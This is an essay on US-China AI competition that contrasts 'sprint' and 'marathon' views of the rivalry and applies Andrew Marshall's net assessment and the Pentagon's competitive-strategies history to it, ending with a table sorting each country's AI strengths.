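# Long-term strategic competition and the view of AI rivalry as a marathon

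## Two views of AI rivalry: a race to a threshold and a contest without an end

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Politicians, company heads and analysts commonly describe their rivalry as a race, but they disagree about what kind of race it is. On the Sprint view, it is a race to a threshold, a level of capability that gives whoever reaches it first a decisive and lasting advantage. On the Marathon view, the rivalry is open-ended and has no such threshold, and sustained effort and wide use of AI decide it, rather than one breakthrough. The Marathon view has a Cold War precedent in the work of Andrew Marshall, a Pentagon official who treated competition with the Soviet Union as a contest with no set end.

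Which view a government holds affects what it builds and what it cancels. Joseph Webster, an energy and security analyst at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, examines the American case in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025). A government that saw the rivalry as a sprint would build enormous data centres for training, the computation that produces a model. It would guard weak points in the supply chain, such as the Spruce Pine facility that produces ultra-pure quartz for semiconductors. It would also give every other long-term defence investment lower priority, which Webster thinks could mean scaling back or even scrapping the Next Generation Air Dominance fighter and the next attack submarine.

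A government that saw AI rivalry as a marathon would care more about inference, the running of finished models for users. It would build smaller data centres close to those users, watch costs, and weigh AI against other programmes case by case. It would give up some of its chance of reaching a decisive threshold first, if such a threshold exists. But if the bet on a sprint fails, Webster reckons, the United States will have spent hundreds of billions of dollars while China cemented its industrial dominance.

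### The vocabulary of the threshold

Most versions of the Sprint view place the threshold at or near artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. Authors set the bar at quite different heights. Webster means human-level intelligence. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, writes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* of systems that match or exceed human performance on most cognitive tasks. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, have in mind a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans. Dario Amodei, who heads the US laboratory Anthropic, speaks of "transformative AI", and in January 2025 he described it as smarter than "almost all humans at almost all things". (The political scientist Jeffrey Ding quotes the phrase in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China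 AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter.)

A system could match an ordinary office worker at most tasks well before it surpasses the best physicists, and a lead would not necessarily become decisive at either point. A forecast that AGI is near therefore does not imply that the threshold for a decisive lead is near.

The argument that AGI would bring lasting power depends on further claims. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how three ideas spread in US policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose their will on all rivals. The usual reason for expecting a sudden arrival is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development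 of better AI systems, which speed it up further. If this loop is strong, a country that enters it six months before its rivals will see its lead grow with each cycle.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. These are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Publishing them gives everyone, including rivals, the finished model, so open-weight releases directly affect how long a developer's lead can last.

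### Four points of disagreement

President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari's *AI slow down*, 2026). The remark makes sense only if the race has a finish line. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, denies that it has one in Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026). He compares frontier laboratories to makers of an ever faster car. Going from 300 to 500 miles an hour matters to racing drivers, but everyone else already has more speed than they can use. Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where he thinks the second-best model may not be good enough. This is a significant concession, since those are fields in which states compete most directly.

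They also disagree about whether a lead lasts. *2028*, Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper on competition with China, argues that a lead grows. More computing power ("compute") lets a laboratory run more experiments, the experiments lead to better algorithms, and the resulting models increasingly help to build their successors. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months this way. Furman expects each country to learn about the other's advances and copy them. He adds that users can easily switch chatbots, whereas leaving Facebook was no use to them if their friends stayed on it.

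Both sides can cite the narrow gap between American and Chinese models. Anthropic itself puts American models only "at least several months" ahead. Those who see the rivalry as a marathon consider such a gap normal between capable competitors. Anthropic attributes it to chips that reach Chinese laboratories through loopholes in US export controls and to distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the company is right, policy can widen the gap, and its present size is little evidence of how long a well-guarded lead would last.

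The two views differ more subtly on resources. Sprinters know that compute is scarce, but they count on the scarcity to hold back the rival. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% of the total computing power of its American competitor Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Sprinters also see their own side's costs as small compared with a permanent prize. On the Marathon view, both sides pay year after year, and money that goes into data centres does not go into ships or power lines. These sums are large enough to matter. Webster puts US private investment in AI at $109 billion in 2024, with aggressive estimates of capital spending reaching $2.35 trillion by 2030. A rival short of one resource can also compete in other areas. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that the United States would hold the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down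 to compute and the race to AGI", implying that it does not.

Views also differ on what counts as winning. Those who see the rivalry as a sprint think the winner is whoever crosses the threshold first. Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including those to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy, and to shape the technology that other countries use. David Sacks, while he was the Trump White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer. By that definition, a country with the best model could still lose if other countries built on a rival's technology.

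An author's answer on one of these points does not determine their answers on the others. Anthropic is the clearest example. In its paper, Anthropic argues urgently for a lead by 2028, but also warns that the word "race" falsely implies a finish line, since the competition will be "an ongoing contest for advantage". It names four fronts (the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political resilience through the economic transition) and ranks intelligence first. Anthropic thus shares the marathon view that there is no finish line and the sprint view that a lead compounds. These views are compatible because an advantage can grow for years without becoming final.

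### Webster's three camps

Webster sorts people who work on AI and national security into sprinters, marathoners and skeptics. The skeptics think AGI is decades away if it comes at all. His sprinters include Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Ben Buchanan, a technology adviser in the Biden White House. He finds few sprinters in China, with the developer DeepSeek as an important exception. His marathoners include many Chinese technologists and several American China specialists: Chan, Harry Krejsa, William Hannas, Bill Drexel, Elsa Kania and Jordan Schneider. He calls the marathoners the dominant camp among experts in both countries. He names Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Gary Marcus as skeptics. He then derives a policy for each camp.

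| | Sprinters | Marathoners | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hoard advanced chips; keep a strict embargo on China | Optimise for running models; no stated line on export controls | Doubt joint controls with allies, since they hope China will overinvest |
| Energy | Every source, as fast as possible, for giant training sites; squeeze other users such as cryptocurrency | Solar, batteries and gas now; advanced reactors, geothermal power and transmission later | Avoid building generation that may stand idle |
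| Talent | Immediate visas for elite researchers | Science education at home; recruitment through partner countries, perhaps India above all | Digital literacy for the whole population |
| Allies | Share costs as a hedge; expect AGI to give Washington lasting leverage | Build a long-term group of partners, from traditional allies to "swing powers" | No programme beyond the doubts about chip controls |

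Webster gives the marathoners no position on chip export controls, although these are among the most disputed instruments in the debate. That may be fair, because believing in a long contest does not by itself settle whether a government should sell chips. Anthropic, which denies that there is a finish line, wants tighter controls, while Ding, who expects slow effects, doubts their value.

Webster recommends the marathon for now because it lets a government scale its effort up or down as evidence comes in. He warns the skeptics that progress in AI is hard to observe in time and that its benefits reinforce themselves, so a country that waits may have to spend far more to catch up. He raises these problems only against the skeptics, but they also apply, if less strongly, to a government that plans to run a marathon until evidence justifies a sprint.

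The placements are Webster's own judgments from August 2025, when he thought AGI unlikely in the near term, and they predate the AI progress of 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together by itself. Anthropic says the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Some of the people Webster placed have also changed their positions. "Sprinter" no longer describes Amodei's position well, if it ever did. By September 2026, Kumari reports, he was arguing that developers should pace AI so that safety measures can keep up, though he still wanted democracies to stay ahead of China.

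### Three meanings of "marathon"

Webster's marathoners predict that AI will change one sector after another, without AGI by 2030 and possibly without it ever. Other writers use "marathon" differently, and the word has at least three senses.

In late May 2026, Ding argued in ChinAI that general-purpose technologies, which can improve most sectors of an economy, take decades to spread through economies and armies. He calls this a "diffusion marathon" and suggests that AI may not noticeably affect national power for ten years or more. If so, the case for chip controls weakens, because their benefits come early and they later leave China with its own chip industry, safe from future controls.

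Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race*, from July 2025, describes the AI rivalry itself as a contest "that has to be won continually" for as long as AI confers a strategic advantage. It rejects comparisons with the atomic bomb and the moon landing because those projects had clear endpoints. The article also calls for wide adoption of AI through schools, libraries and public institutions. But its claim about the rivalry could hold even if adoption were fast, since two countries might each absorb every new model within months and still never reach a point at which either could stop competing.

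A third use of the marathon metaphor is to call for effort. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper by an advisory firm of former US officials written after the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, declares the race "a marathon, not a sprint" and asks for bipartisan commitment over the coming decade. It still expects a winner, and it says the window for action is a matter of years, not decades. Apart from its opposition to broad export controls, much of the paper would also fit the view of AI rivalry as a sprint. Aberdeen Investments' *Who’s winning the AI race?*, a note from March 2026, uses the same slogan and adds that the finish line "remains distant". Because a marathon has a finish line, the metaphor is an awkward fit for a contest without one.

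### Who gains from each view

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, found a phrase that fits the open-ended idea better. In April 2025 he called the competition with China "a long-term, infinite race", as reported by Cove, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘right behind’ in AI*. He had commercial reasons to like the thought. That same month Washington had restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, and the company expected to lose $5.5 billion by it. A week later he estimated that the Chinese market would be worth about $50 billion within two or three years, according to Fortune (2025). In CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of a think-tank event that December, he said that whoever applies the technology "first and most" wins, and that America should not concede the Chinese market. If adoption decides the contest,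 selling chips to China spreads an American platform. If a threshold is close, the same sale helps a rival to reach it. (Nvidia dismissed Huang on 12 November 2026 and reinstated him eleven days later, as Tatlow (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security*, reports.)

Laboratories have tended to gain from the Sprint view. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Defence contractors and officials also had budgets at stake. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI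 to the military, cited China when they pressed for more Pentagon spending on AI. The department's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic.

If people stand to gain from a view, that is only a reason to check it. Webster makes this point about the sprinters, and he takes their technical case seriously because AI has repeatedly exceeded experts' forecasts. He also notes that the technology founders among them are well placed whichever view is right, since they would keep a first mover's advantage in a marathon too.

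## Net assessment: how Andrew Marshall's office diagnosed a long rivalry

Net assessment compares two rivals by looking at trends, asymmetries and how each side actually behaves, as well as counts of weapons. Andrew Marshall developed it at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, and then practised it for four decades as head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. His picture of the Cold War is the precedent for the Marathon view of AI, but an analyst can use his method without first deciding whether a contest has a finish line.

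### The model that Marshall argued against

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, believed that neither superpower could gain anything by having more nuclear weapons than the other. He put the American lead at the time of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at about 20 to 1, but he saw no way to turn it into usable military power, since even the smaller Soviet arsenal could survive an attack and do catastrophic damage. He assumed that Soviet leaders had drawn the same lesson, and in 1965 he told an interviewer that they had given up the race in numbers. He capped the American force and expected the Soviets to turn towards a consumer economy.

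McNamara explained the Soviet Union's continued missile building as a response to the earlier American build-up. In this action-reaction model, each side's deployments trigger the other's, so restraint by one should slow both. If the model is right, building a new weapon only prompts the other side to match it, which leaves both countries poorer.

But the forecast did badly, as Balzer (2024) recounts in *Knowing Your Enemy*, a sympathetic study of the strategist James Schlesinger. The United States stopped at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 submarine-launched ones. By 1975 the Soviet Union had 1,572 and 815.

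We can't tell from a failed forecast which model would have been right. Soviet planners may have been reacting late, and Balzer himself thinks they learned from the missile crisis that intercontinental weapons mattered. But Schlesinger and Marshall, colleagues at RAND, already had another explanation, drawn from earlier work on what the Soviet armed forces bought.

### What Loftus and Marshall found

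In the 1950s Marshall and Joseph Loftus studied long-term trends in Soviet military spending. The Soviet Union built few weapons that could reach the United States and spent heavily on air defense and on nuclear weapons that could reach Europe. Many American analysts had expected it to rush to build long-range bombers and missiles, because the United States was doing so and a command economy could supposedly pay for anything.

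Loftus and Marshall traced this to history and the interests of the Soviet military services. Germany had invaded in 1941 and bombed Moscow, and Soviet leaders prepared for another attack from the west. Air defence had its own service, which held a leading position in the military. The Ground Forces, which controlled the strategic missiles at first, did not share the US Air Force's interest in striking another continent. The Soviet Union created a separate missile service in 1959, but its planners still put missions on their own continent first.

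These habits lasted after the reasons for them had weakened. During the 1960s, as missiles were overtaking bombers as the main threat, the United States cut back its own air defences, but the Soviet Union kept spending 15 percent of its military budget on them. McNamara called such efforts "the greatest single military error in the world". The spending made little sense as a response to American forces, and is much easier to understand as the budget of a powerful service in a country that remembered German bombers.

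Technical and resource limits might explain part of the pattern instead. Schlesinger accepted that shorter-range weapons were easier to build for a country with limited resources and little experience of advanced research. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was so unsuitable that Moscow had to curtail the programme. Any planner with those constraints might have concentrated on Europe. Continued Soviet spending on air defence is therefore better evidence for Loftus and Marshall's view, since no technical difficulty forced it.

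Their finding also had a limit that matters in any long rivalry, since knowing an organisation's habits helps much more in predicting what it will keep doing than in predicting when it will change. An analyst who assumed that the small Soviet intercontinental forces of the 1950s would stay small would have missed the build-up of the late 1960s, as McNamara did. In 1993 Vitalii Kataev, a senior Russian official, attributed that build-up to "a kind of internal arms race" within the Soviet defence industry. His account supports the organisational view, but it came about 25 years after the build-up, too late for anyone to act on it.

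### The 1972 report

Marshall succeeded Schlesinger as RAND's director of strategic studies in 1968. In April 1972 he drew these ideas together in *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets* (R-862-PR), a classified RAND report for the Air Force. Officials declassified it in 2010, and Stephan Albrecht has translated its preface and summary into German as *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets*.

Marshall started from the belief that the United States was in a prolonged strategic arms competition with the Soviet Union and would remain in it for the foreseeable future, whatever came of the arms control talks then under way. He also believed that the competition was essentially unavoidable, but that Washington could influence its character, partly through agreements and more through its own conduct.

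He then criticized the usual action-reaction hypotheses, which tied the development of each side's forces closely to the other's, as either demonstrably false or highly questionable. The more serious classified studies showed a slower and more complicated process. Over short periods each side had roughly fixed resources, and internal bargaining in both Washington and Moscow delayed and weakened responses to a rival's decision or a new technology.

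If planners with a limited budget insure against every Soviet development that is possible but unlikely, they run out of money for the likely ones. Marshall thought the United States had been able to plan this way while it was far ahead, but no longer could now that the Soviet Union was spending on a comparable scale. He also worried that the rising cost of American weapons might price the United States out of the competition.

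Marshall's list of likely American aims is broader than his quarrel with McNamara suggests. It includes deterring nuclear attack on the United States and its allies, keeping the competition stable, lowering the risk of accidental war, limiting the spread of nuclear material, making American forces more efficient, and making it harder for the Soviet Union to stay competitive. Stability was no longer the overriding goal, and he expected the goals to conflict.

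In *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies*, a review for the Pentagon, Andre (1990) wrote that Marshall saw a "continuing, essentially endless, military-economic-political competition" in which both sides had limited resources. To be efficient, the United States had to achieve its goals at less cost than the Soviets would need to achieve theirs.

The test compares the two sides' costs, so an expensive programme can pass if the Soviet Union must pay still more to reach its own goal, and a cheap one can fail if the Soviet Union can reach its goal for less. The test also depends on knowing what that goal is, because a planner who gets it wrong will misjudge the Soviet cost even with good spending figures.

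Andre finished his review in November 1990. The Soviet Union dissolved thirteen months later, so "endless" was wrong as a forecast. It holds up better as an instruction to planners, who didn't know when the rivalry would end and would have been foolish to exhaust themselves by a particular date. Marshall's own wording was more tentative. He asked for a study of the competition's main features partly to check whether his starting assumptions were true.

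But he also wanted to persuade people of them. The first benefit he claimed for the new framework was that it would help rebut common objections to particular weapons programmes, especially objections based on the stability of the arms race. He listed making a public case that the long competition was inevitable as one of the near-term tasks. Asking the same people to test an assumption and promote it is awkward, especially when the client is an air force with weapons to buy.

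### The method, step by step

An assessment starts by defining the competition. The Pentagon usually asked whether to buy a particular weapon for a particular mission. Marshall wanted it to ask first what strategy would be advantageous across that whole area of the rivalry. For a new bomber, this meant studying the contest between American bombers and Soviet air defences over many years, including what each side had already spent and what it would find hard to abandon.

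The analyst then looks for trends and asymmetries. McNamara's ratio of 20 to 1 described a single moment. A trend line would have shown how quickly the gap was closing, and a study of asymmetries would have shown that the two forces had developed to do different jobs. In a commentary for RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, Yang Zi defines net assessment as a comparative analysis of the United States and its adversaries. The assessment is "net" because it compares the two sides. An intelligence estimate of Soviet forces alone, however accurate, would not show whether American forces could cope with them.

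Comparing rivals requires estimating their military power, and Marshall (1966) admitted in *Problems of Estimating Military Power* that there seemed to be "only problems and very few, well-accepted adequate methods" for doing so. Around 1960, for example, a count of intercontinental missiles would have made the Soviet Union look weak, while a count of nuclear weapons within range of West Germany would have made it look formidable. The two counts measure different things, so an analyst who picks one has already gone some way towards a conclusion.

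The most distinctive part of the method is studying how the rival's organisations make decisions. Marshall had been interested in organisational behaviour since the early 1960s, and he and Schlesinger travelled to Harvard Business School to talk to management experts. Schlesinger came to see the Soviet defence establishment as a set of "sluggish organisms" with outdated doctrines. By the end of the 1970s, this was one of two recognised schools of thought on military rivalry. Shishko (1979), in *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future*, distinguished the business policy approach, which includes Marshall's work, from a "neotraditional economics" approach.

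Marshall's 1972 report proposed some tools. In planning games, players would develop American and Soviet forces side by side over several years, which would force them to notice budgets and delays on both sides. Bayesian methods, which assign probabilities to possible developments and revise them as evidence arrives, would replace the habit of preparing for the worst case. Intelligence agencies would build better models of Soviet decision-making, which would represent many organisations with conflicting goals instead of a single rational decision-maker.

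The last step is to deliver a diagnosis and leave the prescription to the defence secretary, because an analyst who recommends a missile has a stake in finding the weakness that it would exploit. Marshall did not always leave the prescription to others. In the 1972 report he urged planners to steer the arms competition towards areas of American advantage, and in the 1970s he took part in revising nuclear targeting policy.

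### The Office of Net Assessment and its critics

Schlesinger became defence secretary in 1973. By Balzer's account, he made Marshall director of the new Office of Net Assessment that October, though Andre dates Marshall's tenure from 1974. The office's main job was to assess military balances, but Schlesinger also wanted research on Soviet perceptions. Marshall later said the aim was to find out what the Soviets paid attention to in the United States and what seemed to impress them.

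Marshall said the research had shown that the top Soviet leaders were intent on counterforce, the ability to destroy an enemy's weapons and other military targets rather than its cities. If so, a force that Americans considered sufficient to deter might not look sufficient in Moscow. A 1978 review under President Carter accepted the point and recommended plans that would make a Soviet victory "as seen through Soviet eyes" as improbable as possible.

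In 1986, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger based a department-wide initiative on Marshall's ideas. In October 2013, when the Pentagon was considering closing Marshall's office, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House wrote to Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel to object. They called the office "a central repository" for long-range strategic thinking, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Marshall remained director until January 2015.

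Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did close the office. In a memo dated 13 March 2025, which Breaking Defense made public in *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), he reassigned all its staff and cancelled the related contracts. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, immediately said the department would rebuild the office to fit its strategic priorities (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). In October 2025 Hegseth restored it with a lower standing and a smaller budget.

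The complaints surrounding the closure were mostly about money and politics. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, had accused the office a month earlier of "egregious waste, fraud and abuse". *Hegseth razing Pentagon think tank linked to Crossfire Hurricane*, a report in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, added that the office seemed to have spent its funds on pet projects and neglected its core duty. On 14 March a Pentagon social media account accused the office of taking part in a "Russian collusion hoax" against Trump. RSIS took the post as support for the view that the decision was at least partly political. An audit could settle the charge of waste, but none of these complaints establishes whether the office's assessments were good.

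CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, defended the office, crediting it with foreseeing the return of great-power competition and China's military challenge several decades ahead. The office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, which is very little by Pentagon standards, so a single good warning might justify the cost of many failures.

A friend of the office will naturally remember the warnings that came true. Judging its record would also require knowing the ones that didn't, and the office kept much of its work secret. A New York Times report, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), called the office "often secretive and sometimes opaque". Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since a rival could use a published list of its weaknesses to fix them, but it means outsiders have had to take a good deal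 on trust. Loftus and Marshall's own studies of Soviet forces were also classified.

Even if the documents were open, some of the claims would be hard to test. Balzer argues that the Soviet Union ignored American restraint in the 1960s but spent more on air defence in the 1980s in response to new American bombers and missiles. Both could be true, because a leadership that feared for its survival might disregard restraint and overreact to a threat. But unless planners can use this explanation to predict which American moves will get a response, it is not useful to them, because it would fit anything the Soviets did.

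The method's early results made the Soviet threat look smaller. Loftus and Marshall gave Schlesinger reason to doubt the supposed Soviet lead in bombers and missiles, and as defence secretary he told Congress that the Soviets were not "ten feet tall". It is still reasonable to suspect the method of inflating threats. If an analyst concludes that a rival will not reciprocate restraint, it becomes easier to argue for new weapons, and Marshall was open in his 1972 report about wanting to make that argument easier. A fair verdict would have to consider each assessment separately.

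### What Washington and Beijing say they want from AI

An assessment of the AI rivalry also has to begin with what each government is competing for. Washington has described its goal in more than one way. The White House called its July 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*, which suggests a finish line to reach before China does. Sacks's goal of a world that runs on American technology is closer to a market share, which the United States would have to defend every year.

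Beijing's documents are also mixed. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is largely about getting AI into industry, public services and daily life. This fits Chan's picture of several races at once, and his remark to Congress about compute and AGI suggests that the two countries are strong in different races.

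If Chan is right, Americans who judge China only by its progress towards AGI are repeating McNamara's mistake of expecting a rival to share one's own goals. An analyst could just as easily make the opposite mistake by taking Beijing's talk of adoption at face value and overlooking a Chinese laboratory that is pursuing AGI directly, as Webster thinks DeepSeek is.

Marshall's test of cost is also harder to apply when rivals have different aims. If Washington wants to reach AGI first and Beijing wants AI in every factory, both could succeed at very different costs, and the cheaper success would not necessarily be the better one. Almost any spending on AGI would have been worthwhile if it brought a decisive strategic advantage, but putting AI in factories would have been the better use of money if AGI brought only a slightly better model for six months. The test works only once someone has estimated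 what each goal is worth, and the Sprint and Marathon views differ on those estimates.

Choosing measures is no easier now than it was in 1966. Nvidia produces far more computing power than Huawei, yet the best American models are only months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The first comparison is between two companies, not two countries, and Nvidia sells to much of the world. An assessment has to explain why such a large lead in computing power comes with such a small lead in models.

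Anthropic blames the small American lead on chip loopholes and the copying of American models through distillation. Another possibility is that extra computing power gives its owners less of a lead than they expect. If Anthropic is right, the gap between models should widen once Washington closes the loopholes and stops the copying. Otherwise, it should barely change. Unlike most claims about a long rivalry, this can be checked within a few years.

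It is also unclear how much of China's behaviour is a response to the United States. Ding's objection to export controls, that they will eventually leave China with its own chip industry, assumes that China is reacting to American policy. That is probably right in part. But Beijing set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before Washington's broad controls of October 2022, so China would have built some of that industry anyway. To find out how much, an analyst would have to track Chinese spending over a long period and see which organisations wanted the money, as Loftus and Marshall did for Soviet spending.

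Soviet air defence was an arm of the state, but in AI, private companies in both countries make many of the important decisions, and they have customers and investors to satisfy. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, which is not American policy, and DeepSeek's ambitions may differ from Beijing's. An assessment that treated either country as a single player would miss much of what drives the competition.

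### Pillsbury and the hundred-year plan

Michael Pillsbury's *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015) is the best-known attempt to read China's long-term intentions. Pillsbury, a former Pentagon official, had studied Chinese military writing for Marshall's office. He began with a complaint Marshall would have recognised, that American officials had assumed for decades that China wanted to become like the United States. He argued instead that Chinese hawks had persuaded the country's leaders to adopt a secret plan to replace the United States as the leading power by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, and to conceal the aim until then.

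Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, examined the book's evidence in a 2019 article, *Shaky Foundations*. He concluded that Pillsbury's sources did not support his main claims.

Whatever the quality of the sources, an analyst who assumes a secret plan will treat mild official statements as deception and belligerent ones as candour, so hardly anything a Chinese leader could say would count against the assumption. Hawks are also a poor guide to a government's intentions, since they write to change its policy as often as to describe it. Beijing may well have long-range ambitions, but a hundred-year plan would require ministries, armed services and companies to work toward the same goals for a century. Loftus and Marshall found that the Soviet services did not manage such coordination even under a command economy.

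The State Council's target for 2030 is open to the same kind of misreading. A reader who expects a sprint can take it as the date by which Beijing means to reach AGI, while one who expects a marathon can take it as another deadline in a system that runs on multi-year plans. How China allocates its chips would be better evidence. A government racing for AGI would concentrate its scarce supply in one or two laboratories, while a government that mainly wanted adoption would let it spread across provinces and firms.

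## Competitive strategies: choosing where to compete

A state that understands its rival still has to decide where to spend its money. A competitive strategy is a plan for using a state's lasting strengths against a particular rival's lasting weaknesses while allowing for the rival's responses. In 1979 Shishko compared the Pentagon to a firm facing competition, which has to decide what to make as well as how to make it cheaply. A state that is stronger than its rival in every area, or weaker in every area, cannot choose where to compete just by looking for areas where it is stronger.

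### Comparative advantage between rivals

Economists use comparative advantage to explain why a country that makes everything more cheaply than its neighbour still gains from trading with it. Rivals may not trade, but they can use the same comparison to choose where to compete. Suppose two rival states, North and South, can each spend on aircraft or tanks. The first two rows show, with invented numbers, how many units of military capability $1 billion buys.

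| | Aircraft | Tanks |
|---|---|---|
| North | 6 | 3 |
| South | 2 | 2 |
| What South must spend to match $1 billion of North's spending | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |

North gets more for its money than South in both aircraft and tanks, but its advantage is larger in aircraft. South would need $30 billion to match $10 billion of North's spending on aircraft, but only $15 billion to match the same spending on tanks. North should therefore steer the rivalry towards aircraft.

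South should steer the competition towards tanks. If South cared enough to spend twice as much as North, it would get four units of tanks for every three of North's, but still only four units of aircraft for every six of North's.

The sums assume that South has to answer aircraft with aircraft, when it might do better with anti-aircraft missiles. They also assume that a unit of capability is worth the same in both fields. If tanks would decide the war, North would gain little from its cheap lead in the air. So a planner needs to consider the rival's reply and the value of the field, as well as the ratio of costs.

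### The Pentagon's attempt, 1986–1990

On 5 February 1986 Weinberger announced that competitive strategies would be a major theme of the Defense Department for the rest of the Reagan administration. Much of the thinking came from Marshall's 1972 report. Andre lists four assumptions behind the Competitive Strategies Initiative:

- The United States and the Soviet Union were in a long-term competition.
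- Military power was only one part of it, though an important one in peace, crisis and war.
- Both sides had limited resources for defence.
- The Soviets already thought in terms of competitive strategies, and others could learn to.

The last assumption matters more than it may seem to, since a rival that thinks this way is also looking for American weaknesses.

Planners had to work through at least three steps: an American move, the Soviet response and the American counter-response. They planned for a period that began five years ahead, when the Pentagon's existing programme ended, and ran to fifteen, twenty or more years ahead. They looked for lasting Soviet weaknesses, because one the Soviets could fix in two years would be gone before the United States had built anything to exploit it.

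The initiative also had a list of ways to gain leverage. The United States could:

- lead the Soviets to put resources into less threatening forces, such as defensive ones;
- encourage them to keep forces that were easy to defeat, such as air defences at fixed sites;
- make their existing equipment obsolete, as new American bombers did to Soviet air defences;
- build up areas of lasting military competence and so shape the competition;
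- surprise them with capabilities they had not planned for;
- make them doubt that their own plans and weapons would work.

According to the guidelines, "all advantages are only temporary", and how long a US advantage lasted depended on the opponent's ability and willingness to react. Planners were therefore supposed to use time as a weapon, for instance by spacing several actions so that the Soviets could not fully answer one before the next arrived.

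In July 1987 a task force of fifteen began to apply competitive strategies to a conventional war in Europe. It started with more than 100 Soviet vulnerabilities, found 38 possible points of leverage, and judged that only 19 were of direct military interest to the Pentagon. Three months later it had four proposals. One was to attack the main Soviet air bases in waves, led by unmanned aircraft, so that fewer Soviet planes could take off.

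The task force favoured technologies such as unmanned vehicles, special munitions and mines, but hardly any of the manned aircraft and other large systems that the armed services put first. In February 1988 Frank Carlucci, Weinberger's successor, asked the services to protect the task force's ideas in their budget plans. The services and the Joint Staff, which works for the country's top military officers, began to fear for their programmes.

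On 30 November 1988 Deputy Secretary William Taft signed a memo whose policies, in Andre's judgment, "effectively derailed" the initiative. People close to the initiative believed that the services and the Joint Staff had arranged the memo, and Andre writes that independent sources later corroborated this. By January 1989, when the Reagan administration left office, the initiative had essentially ceased to function.

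Andre's review criticizes the initiative's methods. The Pentagon's usual analytic tools suited only the first American move, and planners struggled to think through the Soviet response and the American reply to it. They made little use of analysts who could reason as Soviet planners would. Congress's auditors reported in 1990 that the initiative's computer simulations had not clearly validated its strategies. The council of senior officials in charge never recommended a decision that bore directly on the long-term competition, and the secretary never made one.

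Andre nevertheless calls the initiative "at least a qualified success". He points partly to the alarm in the Soviet press, and suggests the programme may have had more effect in the Soviet Union than in the United States. That reading is generous. The Competitive Strategies Office itself commissioned the review from a contractor that had worked on this kind of planning since 1985, and Soviet writers had reason to denounce any new American programme, good or bad.

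The episode is weak evidence about whether competitive strategies work, since the Pentagon never adopted one. It better shows why they are hard to adopt. Choosing where to compete also means choosing whose budget to cut, and those who expect to lose money will resist.

### Sorting the AI rivalry

The initiative gave policymakers four options for each part of a rivalry. *Competitive Strategies*, a later chapter by Andre on the spread of nuclear and other advanced weapons, gives Cold War examples of each. The United States could keep a lead, as in naval and air forces. It could stay competitive where the lead changed hands, as in tank technology. It could compete from weakness, as it would have had to if outnumbered in a European war. Or it could decline to compete, as it did when the Soviets invested heavily in civil defence.

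For AI in 2026, a reasonable sorting looks like this:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | Keep the lead | Compete from weakness |
| Frontier models | Keep the lead | Compete from weakness |
| Capital | Keep the lead | Do not compete on total spending |
| Electricity | Compete from weakness | Keep the lead |
| Manufacturing and robotics | Compete from weakness | Keep the lead |
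| Engineers | Keep the lead | Compete from weakness |
| Open-weight models | Hold its own | Hold its own |
| Allies | Keep the lead | Compete from weakness |

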